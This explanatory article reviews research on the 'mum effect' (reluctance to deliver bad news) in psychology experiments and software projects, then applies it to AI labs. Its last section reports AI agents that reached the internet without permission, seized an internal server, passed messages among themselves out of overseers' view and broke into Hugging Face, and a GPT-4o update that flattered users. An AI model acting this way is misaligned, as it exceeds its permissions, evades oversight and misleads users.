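# The mum effect: reluctance to pass on bad news in AI labs and AI systems

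## Experiments on people who have bad news to deliver

The mum effect is people's tendency to withhold, delay or soften news that the recipient won't welcome. The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970 after the English word for keeping silent, and wrote it in capitals as an acronym for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Management researchers later used it to explain why bosses learn late that software projects are failing. The same problem may arise in companies that develop advanced AI, where safety warnings have to pass up through layers of staff. AI models sometimes do something loosely similar when they flatter their users or report success on a task they did not complete. Most of the evidence for the mum effect comes from small experiments on students.

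Withholding means leaving out the news, or the bad part of it. Delaying means passing it on late, and softening means passing on a milder version. Withholding and softening can sound quite ordinary. In the experiment in *Attachment Styles and Communication of Displeasing Truths* (2020), participants had to tell another person about a poor score in a game. Some tried to avoid giving the news, for instance by asking whether the researcher had already given the score. Others gave it but added that the scores were irrelevant, or added "I think".

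The cases from medicine are more serious. *Breaking Bad News in the Provider-Recipient Context* (Dibble, 2012), a review by a communication researcher, cites physicians who suspected dementia and waited up to two years before telling the patient or the family. *Being the Best Bearer of Bad Tidings* (Sweeny and Shepperd, 2007) cites a study in which 40% of physicians admitted giving patients inaccurate estimates of how long they would live, most of them too optimistic. Softening bad news is arguably worse for the recipient than delaying it, because a patient who already has a hopeful answer has little reason to ask again.

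### The message for Glenn Lester

Rosen and Tesser told participants they were there to compare deodorants. While a participant worked on this task with one experimenter, a second came in with a message for Glenn Lester, who had not yet arrived. He was to call home immediately because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for him. A little later, an actor playing Lester walked in. Rosen and Tesser recorded whether the participant gave him all of the message, part of it or none, and how long this took.

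*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message. Of those with good news, 82% also told him it was good, but only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after he had asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Those percentages work out to 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19. According to *The MUM Effect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, nine participants with good news gave the full message as soon as Lester came in, compared with only two with bad news.

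The design ruled out several other explanations. People in earlier experiments had toned down a harsh evaluation as they read it out to its subject, but they were also managing the impression they made. Lester was a stranger, so participants had no grudge against him, owed him no favour and were not his boss, friend or subordinate. They had not written the message, were not responsible for what had happened at his home, and could expect no obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups reported feeling equally responsible for passing the message on and were confident that they had understood it, so neither confusion nor a weaker sense of duty explains the gap.

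Still, silence did Lester very little harm, since his family would tell him the news within minutes. A participant might reasonably have thought that a stranger should not be the one to break it.

In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Mary Conlee tested whether it mattered who was there to hear the news. A participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, a call came with the news, and then one actor returned. When it was the actor expecting the news, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When it was the other actor, 85% reported the call and whether the news was good or bad, as Head and colleagues recount. So people will talk about bad news but hesitate to tell the person it affects.

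### Outside the laboratory

The evidence from real settings is thinner. In 1971 Tesser, Rosen and a third researcher studied an agency that decided on aid for disabled people. The staff took longer to notify applicants of refusals than of awards. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) lists this result among the early demonstrations of the effect, but it is weak evidence of reluctance because refusals may need more paperwork than awards.

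*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had dropped them. Each card carried a message that was favourable or unfavourable to the addressee, and either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the favourable cards, but only when the message was important. The pattern held in every city except Madrid. There is no obvious reason for the exception, but it is not enough to overturn the finding.

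Fear of the addressee's anger or contempt can hardly explain why someone who finds a postcard on the Paris métro would leave it there, since the finder will probably never meet the addressee.

### Fear of being judged, or discomfort at causing distress

In a 1975 review, Tesser and Rosen sorted the possible motives for withholding bad news into three groups: concern for oneself, concern for the recipient, and uncertainty about what social norms require. Most later work has treated the first two as competing explanations. Messengers may hold back because the recipient might think badly of them, or because they dislike causing distress and would hold back even if nobody could judge them.

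In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether reluctance to deliver bad news comes from private distress or is a public display. Their participants had to tell a test-taker, who was really an actor, that he or she had done very well or had failed on what looked like an intelligence test. Half of the participants believed that the test-taker could see them, and half believed that they were invisible. Participants who had to report a failure while visible took the longest, and the other three groups did not differ from one another. If the distress were private, unseen messengers should have hesitated just as long as seen ones. Bond and Anderson concluded that the reluctance is a display, a way of not looking callous. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* (Uysal and Oner-Ozkan, 2007), a study of 275 students who imagined having news to deliver, also favoured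 the view that people are protecting their image.

Dibble objected in his 2008 thesis that these messengers were mostly dealing with strangers, whose feelings they had little reason to share. He recruited 165 pairs of women, some of them friends and some strangers. One woman in each pair took a bogus test of social perception. The other was given the test-taker's mark, which Dibble had fixed in advance at 30% or 85%, and had to report it to her. If messengers delay bad news to protect their image, they should deliver it faster to friends, whom they have less need to impress. If they delay out of sympathy, they should deliver it more slowly to friends. Bad news did take longer than good, but friendship made no detectable difference. Dibble later read this result as closer to Bond and Anderson's view, which seems generous, since each theory had predicted a difference. The recordings are more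 informative than the timings. Women reporting a low mark to a friend teased her about it, and messengers cast doubt on the test only when the mark was low, both of which look like ways of softening the news.

Nearly a decade later, the same researcher got a result that supported the opposite conclusion. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's mark on an exam the friend needed to pass to graduate. In the scenario, the friend then asked about the mark face to face, by text message or by email. Dibble analysed the 309 students who correctly remembered which channel the friend had used. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. The channel had no effect. A messenger worried about appearances should have felt worse in person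 than by email, so Dibble took the lack of difference as a sign of private discomfort.

He also asked the students what they feared. Fear of distressing the friend strongly predicted reluctance (a standardised coefficient of .79, where 0 means no relation). Fear of blame predicted it weakly (.12), and fear of making a bad impression did not reliably predict it.

There are two reasons to discount the .79 coefficient. First, the analysis pooled students who had good news with students who had bad news, so part of the coefficient reflects only that people with bad news expect to cause more distress and are also more reluctant. Second, Dibble measured what people said they would feel. According to The Decision Lab, Bond and Anderson suspected that people asked why they kept quiet would present themselves as caring, and a questionnaire makes that easy. However, Bond and Anderson's explanation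 does not easily fit the postcard results, because the finders had no audience. It seems likely that both motives are real, and that fear of being judged matters more with strangers who are watching and concern for the other person matters more with friends, but no experiment has yet shown the main motive changing in this way.

### Whether people avoid bad news or rush to give good news

All the comparisons so far set bad news against good. A gap of 82% to 26% could therefore mean that people avoid delivering bad news, or that they enjoy delivering good news and treat bad news like any other message. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010) added a neutral condition by having 114 participants give a stranger a high, medium or low test score. The lower the score, the longer participants delayed and the more reluctant they were. People seem both to avoid giving bad news and to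 enjoy giving good news, so experiments without a neutral condition overstate how much they avoid bad news.

Messengers may also delay because bad news is harder to phrase. *Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, Wisner and colleagues, 2015) tested this in two experiments, with 135 and 138 participants, by giving some messengers a script so that they had nothing to compose. Both experiments supported the idea that the pause is a form of politeness, perhaps a warning to the listener of what is coming. The second also supported the idea that difficulty with phrasing contributes to the delay. A few seconds' hesitation is therefore weaker evidence of unwillingness than the silence of Rosen and Tesser's participants.

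### Whether recipients dislike the messenger

Messengers have some reason to fear being judged. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, found in eleven experiments that people come to dislike innocent bearers of bad news. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether the participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read out the result. According to *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

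The dislike is directed specifically at the person who delivers the news. In one experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit in which one nurse gave the result of a skin biopsy and a second nurse was there to book the next appointment. Only the first nurse became less likeable when the news was bad. People also dislike the messenger more when the news is unexpected or seems senseless. Travellers who imagined a three-hour flight delay rated the airline employee who announced it especially low if another plane had taken their departure slot.

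John and colleagues think that people try to make sense of bad luck and end up attributing it to whoever is nearby. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. When John and colleagues made it clear that the messenger meant well, people disliked the messenger less. This suggests that messengers can reduce dislike by showing they mean well, though good intentions may be harder to prove when the bad news is about the recipient's own work.

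So silence is somewhat prudent. But the penalty in these experiments was a lower likeability score from someone the messenger would probably never see again. The experiments did not test whether recipients later punish messengers, or how they judge someone who kept quiet and was found out.

### Telling an artist about her own painting

Much bad news is an opinion of the recipient's work, which can be softened far more than a fact about the world, such as Lester's message. DePaulo and Bell (1996) studied this case in *Truth and Investment*. Their experiment is the closest human counterpart to sycophancy, the flattering feedback that AI models give users.

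DePaulo and Bell asked 94 psychology students to look at 19 paintings and pick the two they liked most and the two they liked least. Each student rated these four and wrote down what was good and bad about them. The students learned only afterwards that they would discuss the paintings with an art student, who would never see the ratings. The art student was a woman working with the researchers. During the conversation, she told half of the participants that she had painted one of the pictures they liked and one they disliked. She told the other half that these two were her favourites. The researchers told a third of the participants to be honest, because artists learn only from true reactions, and another third to be polite and try to convince her that they liked her paintings. The rest got no instructions.

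The table gives what participants said about the disliked painting that mattered to the art student.

| Instruction | Said they disliked it | Said they liked it |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 62% | 3% |
| None | 40% | 16% |
| Be polite | 22% | 16% |

The middle row matters most because it shows that people told outright lies without any prompting. Participants with no instructions lied as often as the polite group, whom the researchers had more or less asked to lie. The exact match means little, since 16% of a group of about thirty is some five people. Even when asked to be honest, more than a third of participants were unwilling to say that they disliked the painting.

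Most of the flattery was subtler than lying. DePaulo and Bell had predicted that people would mislead in ways they could later defend as true, and the transcripts support this. When a painting mattered to the art student, participants named more things they liked about it (5.5 on average, against 5.0 for other paintings) and fewer they disliked (3.3 against 3.9). Some of the things they said they liked were not in the notes they had written beforehand. In the polite group, 47% of participants also said outright that they disliked a bad painting in which the art student had no stake, which made hers look better by comparison.

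Participants still conveyed some of their dislike. They had rated the disliked paintings about 2 out of 9. When the art student cared about one of these paintings, they tried to convey a rating of about 4, compared with about 7 for a painting they really liked. An artist who listened closely could have noticed the difference, though the feedback was also positive enough to reassure an artist who wanted reassurance. Outside judges who watched the videotapes noticed the difference, but they still wrongly believed that participants liked the paintings the student cared about slightly more than the others. DePaulo and Bell concede that some participants may have talked themselves into liking the work. The artists were also all women, and people tell more kind lies to women, so participants might have lied less often to men.

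### Small stakes and no boss

People may be less reluctant to deliver bad news when they have a clear duty to do so. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass budget decisions down to their subordinates. The students chose to give bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone, and by two to one for refused pay rises, although the researchers had expected them to use memos for refusals. Unlike Lester's messengers, these students had explicit orders to pass the decision on. Dibble's 2012 review also cites research on bad news known as "black rumours", which people spread readily when the outcome is uncertain, when they share the recipient's fate and when they are close to the recipient.

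It is harder to judge whether these findings hold when the stakes are higher. The experiments involved situations such as a telephone call for a stranger or an undergraduate's painting, where much less was at stake than in a warning that could halt a project. The figures on physicians suggest that they still soften bad news when the stakes are high, but these figures are self-reported and include no comparison with good news. Higher stakes might make people more reluctant to speak if they have more to lose, or quicker to speak if they foresee real harm.

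The messengers in these experiments also had little to fear from the people they addressed, unlike an employee who risks a salary and a career by giving a superior bad news. Most were students who either talked to other students or played managers talking to subordinates. Uysal and Oner-Ozkan varied how much the messenger depended on the recipient, but only in an imagined scenario.

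## Studies of failing software projects

Employees on a failing software project often have to give bad news to people who control their pay and prospects. Since the late 1990s, researchers who study computing in organisations have examined how employees handle this, mostly through role-play experiments, surveys and interviews.

Software projects suit research on the mum effect because their progress is hard to see. Most of what a software team produces is intangible, and *A tale behind Mum Effect* (Ramingwong and Ramingwong, 2013) argues that this makes silence far more damaging. Even the team may not know how far it has got. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) points out that judging a project's status takes expertise and often comes down to opinion. Executives therefore depend on what the team tells them, and they can't easily distinguish an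 honest mistake from a deliberately optimistic report.

A notorious example is CONFIRM, a reservation system that Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and the technology company AMRIS tried to build together. It failed at a cost of $125 million. According to *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007), several team members apparently knew about serious technical problems and did not disclose them in time. Senior managers said they were surprised and blamed their employees. But managers have an obvious reason to say nobody told them after a failure, so it is hard to know from such a case whether the staff kept quiet or the managers did not listen.

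### Deciding whether to report

Mark Keil, who has led much of this research, and his colleagues took their model from work on whistle-blowing, which means reporting a wrong or a danger to someone able to act on it. Dozier and Miceli proposed the original model in 1985, drawing on studies of why bystanders do or don't help in an emergency. In the version for software projects, employees who notice a problem judge whether it should be reported. The more strongly they believe it should, the more personally responsible they feel for reporting it, which makes them more willing to speak up.

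Engineers may therefore fail to report a problem for reasons that have little to do with fear. Some may think the problem is too small to mention, while others may think it is serious but assume that the project manager will raise it. An engineer may also accept responsibility for reporting the problem but be too frightened to do so.

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) tested the model with a role-play experiment about a troubled project. They varied how much harm would follow if the project failed because someone had kept quiet, and how badly people on the project had behaved. They found some differences between reporting the problem inside the organisation and reporting it to outsiders. Participants who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command. According to Park, the model explained 24% of the variation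 in willingness to report.

Fifteen years later, Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. As in the original, participants who thought that someone ought to report the problem felt more responsible for doing so, but only for reporting it internally. However, those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. Perceived wrongdoing also had no reliable effect on how responsible people felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and new laws may have made people more sensitive to wrongdoing, but it is unclear why this would make employees who feel responsible less willing to report. Keil and his collaborators have found the expected link between responsibility and willingness in several other experiments, but the failed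 replication still deserves some weight because none of the original researchers were involved.

### Climate, blame and deadlines

Later experiments added features of the workplace to the model. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, looked at organisational climate, meaning how receptive people think their organisation is to bad news, and information asymmetry, where an employee knows something the boss cannot easily find out. Economists who study people acting on someone else's behalf would expect employees to exploit such knowledge. Both factors influenced willingness to report, and this model explained 38% of the variation in that willingness.

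Park studied what causes a climate of silence, which is management researchers' term for a shared belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. He wrote eight versions of a scenario, varying the company's structures and policies, its managers' behaviour, and how far top managers differed demographically from their staff. All three contributed to a climate of silence. Participants in such a climate were less willing to report the problem and less likely to think that anyone ought to report it, so the climate seems to affect people's judgement as well as their courage.

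Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, studied the wish to save face. They ran a role-play experiment in the United States and South Korea in which some participants could shift the blame for a problem to someone else. Being able to shift blame significantly affected Americans' willingness to report the problem, but its effect on Koreans was not statistically significant. When participants had nobody else to blame, the two groups were about equally willing to report. This counts against the idea that Koreans are simply more reluctant to give bad news. However, the evidence that the two groups respond differently to blame-shifting is weaker than it seems, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is similar in size in both.

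*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) reports an experiment in which the scapegoat was an outside vendor. Park's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. He and his colleagues recruited 192 American undergraduates and kept the 159 who completed the questionnaire and showed they understood the scenario. Each played a member of a team building a product with a serious defect in one of its two main modules. The experiment varied whether the vendor or the participant was responsible for the faulty module, and whether delivery was due in one month or twelve.

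The table shows how strongly each belief predicted the next, in standardised coefficients.

| Belief | What it predicted | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ought to report this | It is my responsibility | 0.61 |
| It is my responsibility | I am willing to report it | 0.49 |
| The vendor is at fault | Someone ought to report this | 0.35 |
| The vendor is at fault | I am willing to report it | 0.16 |
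| Time is short | Someone ought to report this | 0.22 |
| Time is short | It is my responsibility | 0.12 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives the total effect on willingness. The total is about 0.26 for a vendor's fault (0.16 + 0.35 × 0.61 × 0.49) and about 0.12 for time pressure (0.22 × 0.61 × 0.49 + 0.12 × 0.49). The experiment may have understated the effect of time pressure, because even participants with twelve months to go rated the urgency at about 5 out of 7.

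Park and colleagues conclude that employees are more likely to report a problem when an outside vendor caused it, provided the vendor can't hide it from them. Conversely, people seem most reluctant to report their own mistakes, which is worrying because these are often the problems they know most about.

### How often status reports mislead

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for managers by Keil and three colleagues, draws on 14 of their own studies. It states that project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. If the ratio were exactly two to one, about 40% of all reports would be too optimistic and 20% would be too pessimistic, and the mum effect can't explain the pessimistic ones.

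That figure rests on less evidence than the article implies. In their academic paper of the same year, Keil and colleagues trace it to work that grew out of a computer simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. They also limit it to high-risk projects and say that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. It is safer to conclude that biased reports are common and usually too favourable.

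In a survey of roughly 250 people working on state government projects, those who were more ambitious or more inclined to take risks were more likely to misreport their project's status. In another survey of government workers, people misreported more in workplaces that tolerated self-interest and less in those that followed rules strictly.

Companies often put a senior executive in charge of an important project to protect its budget and keep it moving. This may make the project's reports less accurate. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a survey in which project managers were more likely to write optimistic reports when the executive had more power over their careers. In another study, project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project if a senior manager had conceived and repeatedly championed it.

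The size and importance of projects may also explain the link with powerful sponsors. Companies presumably give their most powerful sponsors to their largest and most important projects, which may attract biased reports whoever is in charge. *Biased project status reports* (Thompson, Iacovou and Smith, 2009), a survey of 91 professionals on government projects, found more bias when projects were large or important. A survey of existing projects can't easily separate the effect of a powerful sponsor from the effect of a project's size or importance.

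### Auditors and distrust

Executives who can't trust status reports can send in auditors. Keil and colleagues studied a US state that did this through an oversight board, which reviewed large software projects and could cut off their funding. The researchers interviewed 95 people, some more than once, about nine projects. When they chose the projects, the board rated eight as green, or routine, and one as needing attention. The researchers found misreporting on eight of the nine.

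The tactics were often subtle. One team moved unfinished work into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3" that were outside the auditors' remit. Another met its deadlines by dropping features from each release and did not explain this in its reports. On a public-safety system that had already cost more than $25 million, staff answered only the questions the auditors asked.

On five projects, the researchers saw a full cycle of distrust. Project staff thought the auditors' questions were unfair, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made the staff more defensive. At the agency responsible for the public-safety system, the distrust began with an earlier project that a former head of technology had hidden from the board because she expected it to object. The board found out and questioned her successor in public, and the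 agency's staff felt that it treated them more harshly than others afterwards.

Strict audits probably backfire mainly where auditors and the people they audit already distrust each other, and the evidence doesn't show that audits generally do harm. The team that invented the extra phases had faced little scrutiny, because the auditors hadn't noticed what it was doing. On another project, the board threatened to make the agency pay for an external audit. The managers then changed how they reported, and the auditors eventually relaxed. Thompson and colleagues also found more bias on projects that lacked controls.

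### The deaf effect

Auditors face the same problem when they report to executives. *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) describes telephone interviews with 42 information systems auditors, about 30 of whom discussed whistle-blowing. Reporting trouble is part of an auditor's job, which should make auditors unusually willing to do it, but one said that telling an executive vice-president to cancel a favourite project would probably be "career suicide". Another had lost a job after blowing the whistle once and, with a house and a family, would not risk it again.

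Other auditors did speak up, and executives ignored them. Keil called this the deaf effect, a decision-maker's failure to heed reported bad news. One auditor wrote report after report and took the problem as high as possible. The company eventually took the auditor to lunch, expressed its appreciation and said it would no longer need the auditor.

The launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, may be another example. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a consulting firm gave a clear warning in March 2013, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. The site failed badly when it opened in October.

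When some employees withhold bad news, executives can become less likely to believe the employees who report it. One auditor in Keil's interviews thought that management had dismissed the audit team's concerns partly because the project manager, the head of information systems and an operations manager were giving a different account. An executive who hears one alarming account and three reassuring ones might reasonably believe the majority.

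Experiments suggest that the messenger's standing also matters. When 60 students evaluated a negative report, they were more likely to think it relevant if its author seemed credible, and this affected whether they ignored it. In a follow-up, people more often ignored messengers who, unlike auditors or risk managers, had no official role in reporting problems. The auditors' experience shows that an official role is not enough, but it may help if the role carries real authority. Auditors told Keil that banks, which have large audit departments, listen to them much more carefully than companies with token ones.

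### An illustration with four levels of management

Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes it on with probability 0.8. If the levels act independently, the probability that the warning reaches the top is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows that a warning can easily get lost even when each manager is fairly reliable.

Managers in the same company share a climate, so they tend to be open or silent together. If half of all companies are open and pass on a warning with a probability of 0.95 at each level, and the other half are closed and do so with a probability of 0.65, the average is still 0.8. But the average chance that a warning reaches the top rises from 0.41 to about 0.50, with a chance of 0.81 in an open company and only 0.18 in a closed one.

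The calculation also treats a warning as either intact or lost. In practice, a manager may soften it, which gives the next manager less reason to think it should be reported. The probability of passing it on could therefore fall at each level.

When more than one person knows about a problem, each may rely on the others to report it. Smith Brain Trust, a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, describes three studies, including experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, in which people were less willing to raise a problem when others knew about it too. This held even after the researchers allowed for whether participants thought that speaking up was safe and worthwhile. The effect could remove most of the benefit of having a second route to the top. If each manager passes on a warning with probability 0.8, a single chain of four managers succeeds with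 probability 0.41, and at least one of two independent chains succeeds with probability 0.65. If relying on others lowered each manager's probability to 0.7, the figure for two chains would fall to 0.42.

### Remedies

Keil and his colleagues advise executives to check status reports with people at several levels of the organisation. They also suggest that project managers report to a separate project office as well as to the sponsor, and that the head of that office mentor them. They particularly emphasise trust. When they asked members of a professional association for project managers about a hypothetical failing project, trust in one's supervisor affected willingness to expose the problem more than any other factor they considered.

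These suggestions are sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from surveys, interviews and role-play. A proper test would introduce a remedy on some projects and not on others, then compare the reports with the projects' real condition. The most encouraging example in the state government study is the one project without misreporting, where staff spent time with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain. But this is a single project, and its staff may have had less to hide.

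Some evidence also suggests that accurate reporting is worth the effort. In *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Smith and Thompson surveyed people who sent status reports and people who received them. Both groups linked better reports with better project outcomes. But honest reporting is easier when a project is going well, so good outcomes may partly explain good reports.

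### Intentions and self-reports

The role-play experiments measure what people say they would do, and another of Park's experiments suggests that this may be far from what they would actually do. Participants imagined finding a serious software bug, which in one version could bankrupt 99% of the clients who used an investment system. In the scenario, their boss disliked hearing about bugs, the company had fired people for reporting them, and nobody would ever know if they kept quiet. Even so, their average willingness to report the bug was about 5.5 out of 7 across all versions. The auditors in Keil's interviews, who had real salaries to lose, were often much less willing to speak up.

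Role-play is still useful for comparing conditions, such as a vendor being at fault versus the employee. But it is a poor guide to how many people would speak up in a real project, and even the comparisons could change if fear of losing a job outweighed everything else.

Surveys cover real projects but depend on people's accounts of their own honesty. Someone who misleads an executive may also mislead a researcher, even in an anonymous survey, and people who soften their reports without fully admitting it to themselves can't describe this accurately. These errors may distort the reasons given for hiding bad news as well as the estimates of how often it happens. A project manager who regrets having hidden a problem may later remember the boss as less trustworthy than the boss seemed at the time. Distrust would then look like the cause of the silence when it was partly an excuse for it.

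## Case reports on whether safety warnings reach the heads of AI labs

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the mum effect inside an AI lab. A researcher would need to know what staff privately thought about a risk, what they told their managers and what the chief executive heard, and labs keep all of this confidential. The available evidence is case reports: companies' accounts of their own failures, emails that journalists have seen, and the stories of people who lost their jobs. Such reports can show that a warning failed to reach the right person at least once, but not how often this happens or whether AI labs are worse than other companies.

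For each case, it helps to ask whether anyone noticed the problem, whether they reported it upward, whether leaders heeded the report, and what happened to the person who made it. As with the CONFIRM reservation system, outsiders may struggle to tell the mum effect from the deaf effect. Leaders may also have understood a warning and decided that something else, such as a release date, mattered more. These problems need different remedies. An anonymous hotline may encourage frightened staff to speak, but it will do little about an executive who has read the warning and disagrees.

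### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Before the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, the agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists several earlier occasions when staff saw that something was wrong, and the alert that finally led them to the cause.

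| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, security responders traced suspicious activity to a test whose agents were using the messages | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found that agents had taken control of the server | They took it offline and fixed some flaws, and tests resumed on 7 July |
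| 19 July | Another automated alert led responders to the same kind of test | They stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The observation in late May is the most likely instance of the mum effect, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told. The team may have kept quiet, told a manager who did nothing, or thought the matter too ordinary to report. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem in training and testing, and people who see a fault every week can easily stop seeing it as news.

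The responders to the 27 June alert knew that day that agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. For more than a week, the information had not reached those leaders in a form they could use. OpenAI does not explain why. Fear is a possible reason, but the on-call staff had already decided that the test was safe to continue, so they may have seen little to pass on.

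Outsiders can't fill in the gaps. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the three investigators had six days and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the team's observation in May.

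OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now drawing up a list of model behaviours that staff must escalate and deciding in advance who may stop a test. When a serious alert arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Automated monitoring means that no employee has to risk their career to raise the first alarm, but the June alert was automated and people still misinterpreted it. Pausing by default is a sensible response to that failure because a worried employee no longer has to persuade anyone that the danger is real.

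### Two emails to executives

At least one related warning did reach OpenAI's top executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the breach. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new protections.

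The executives replied to the employees and gave a reason, so the headline isn't quite right that they ignored the emails. They seem to have considered the warning and put deadlines first, although a reply about deadlines doesn't prove that they understood the risk. The employees seem to have been right about the gap in monitoring. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

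It is less clear whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, knew about the emails. According to Yang (2026), in a Chinese summary of the investigation for DoNews, OpenAI staff said the company's president and its head of information security made most everyday security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

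The same investigation found that outside security researchers had reported flaws in OpenAI's systems and that the company had at first disregarded their reports. These researchers had no boss at OpenAI to fear. If their account is right, getting people to speak up would solve only part of the problem.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's own account of a failed product launch shows more clearly how leaders weigh a warning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

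In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

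The testers noticed something and reported it, and the people in charge considered it. There is no sign that the testers suffered for speaking up. But their warning was vague. They commented on the model's tone and style, and OpenAI says nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during this hands-on testing. The testers may have softened a stronger opinion, as DePaulo and Bell's participants did when they talked to the art student, or been unsure what was bothering them.

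A vague impression is easy to dismiss when the figures show that users are happy. In this case the figures were also misleading, because people tend to like flattery, so the fault itself may have improved the figures. A failing software project tends to miss its deadlines, which gives executives a reason to doubt a cheerful report. A flattering model can produce good news at every level up to the chief executive, even if no one hides anything.

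OpenAI promised to block public launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the user figures looked good. The two employees' emails, however, were about the safety of tests inside the company, where the pressure to meet a release date apparently still prevailed.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

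A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. They also say that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs, and that the company was still working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way.

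Each of them gave a different explanation for the dismissals. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said that the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The letter adds that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive email. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

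OpenAI rejects this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said what information the three mishandled or how.

The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. Employers often have legitimate reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and people fired for misconduct have a reason to say they acted on principle. The two sides may disagree mainly about whether what Korbak and Wang did was wrong, rather than about the facts, since Korbak's and Wang's own accounts both concern the handling of information.

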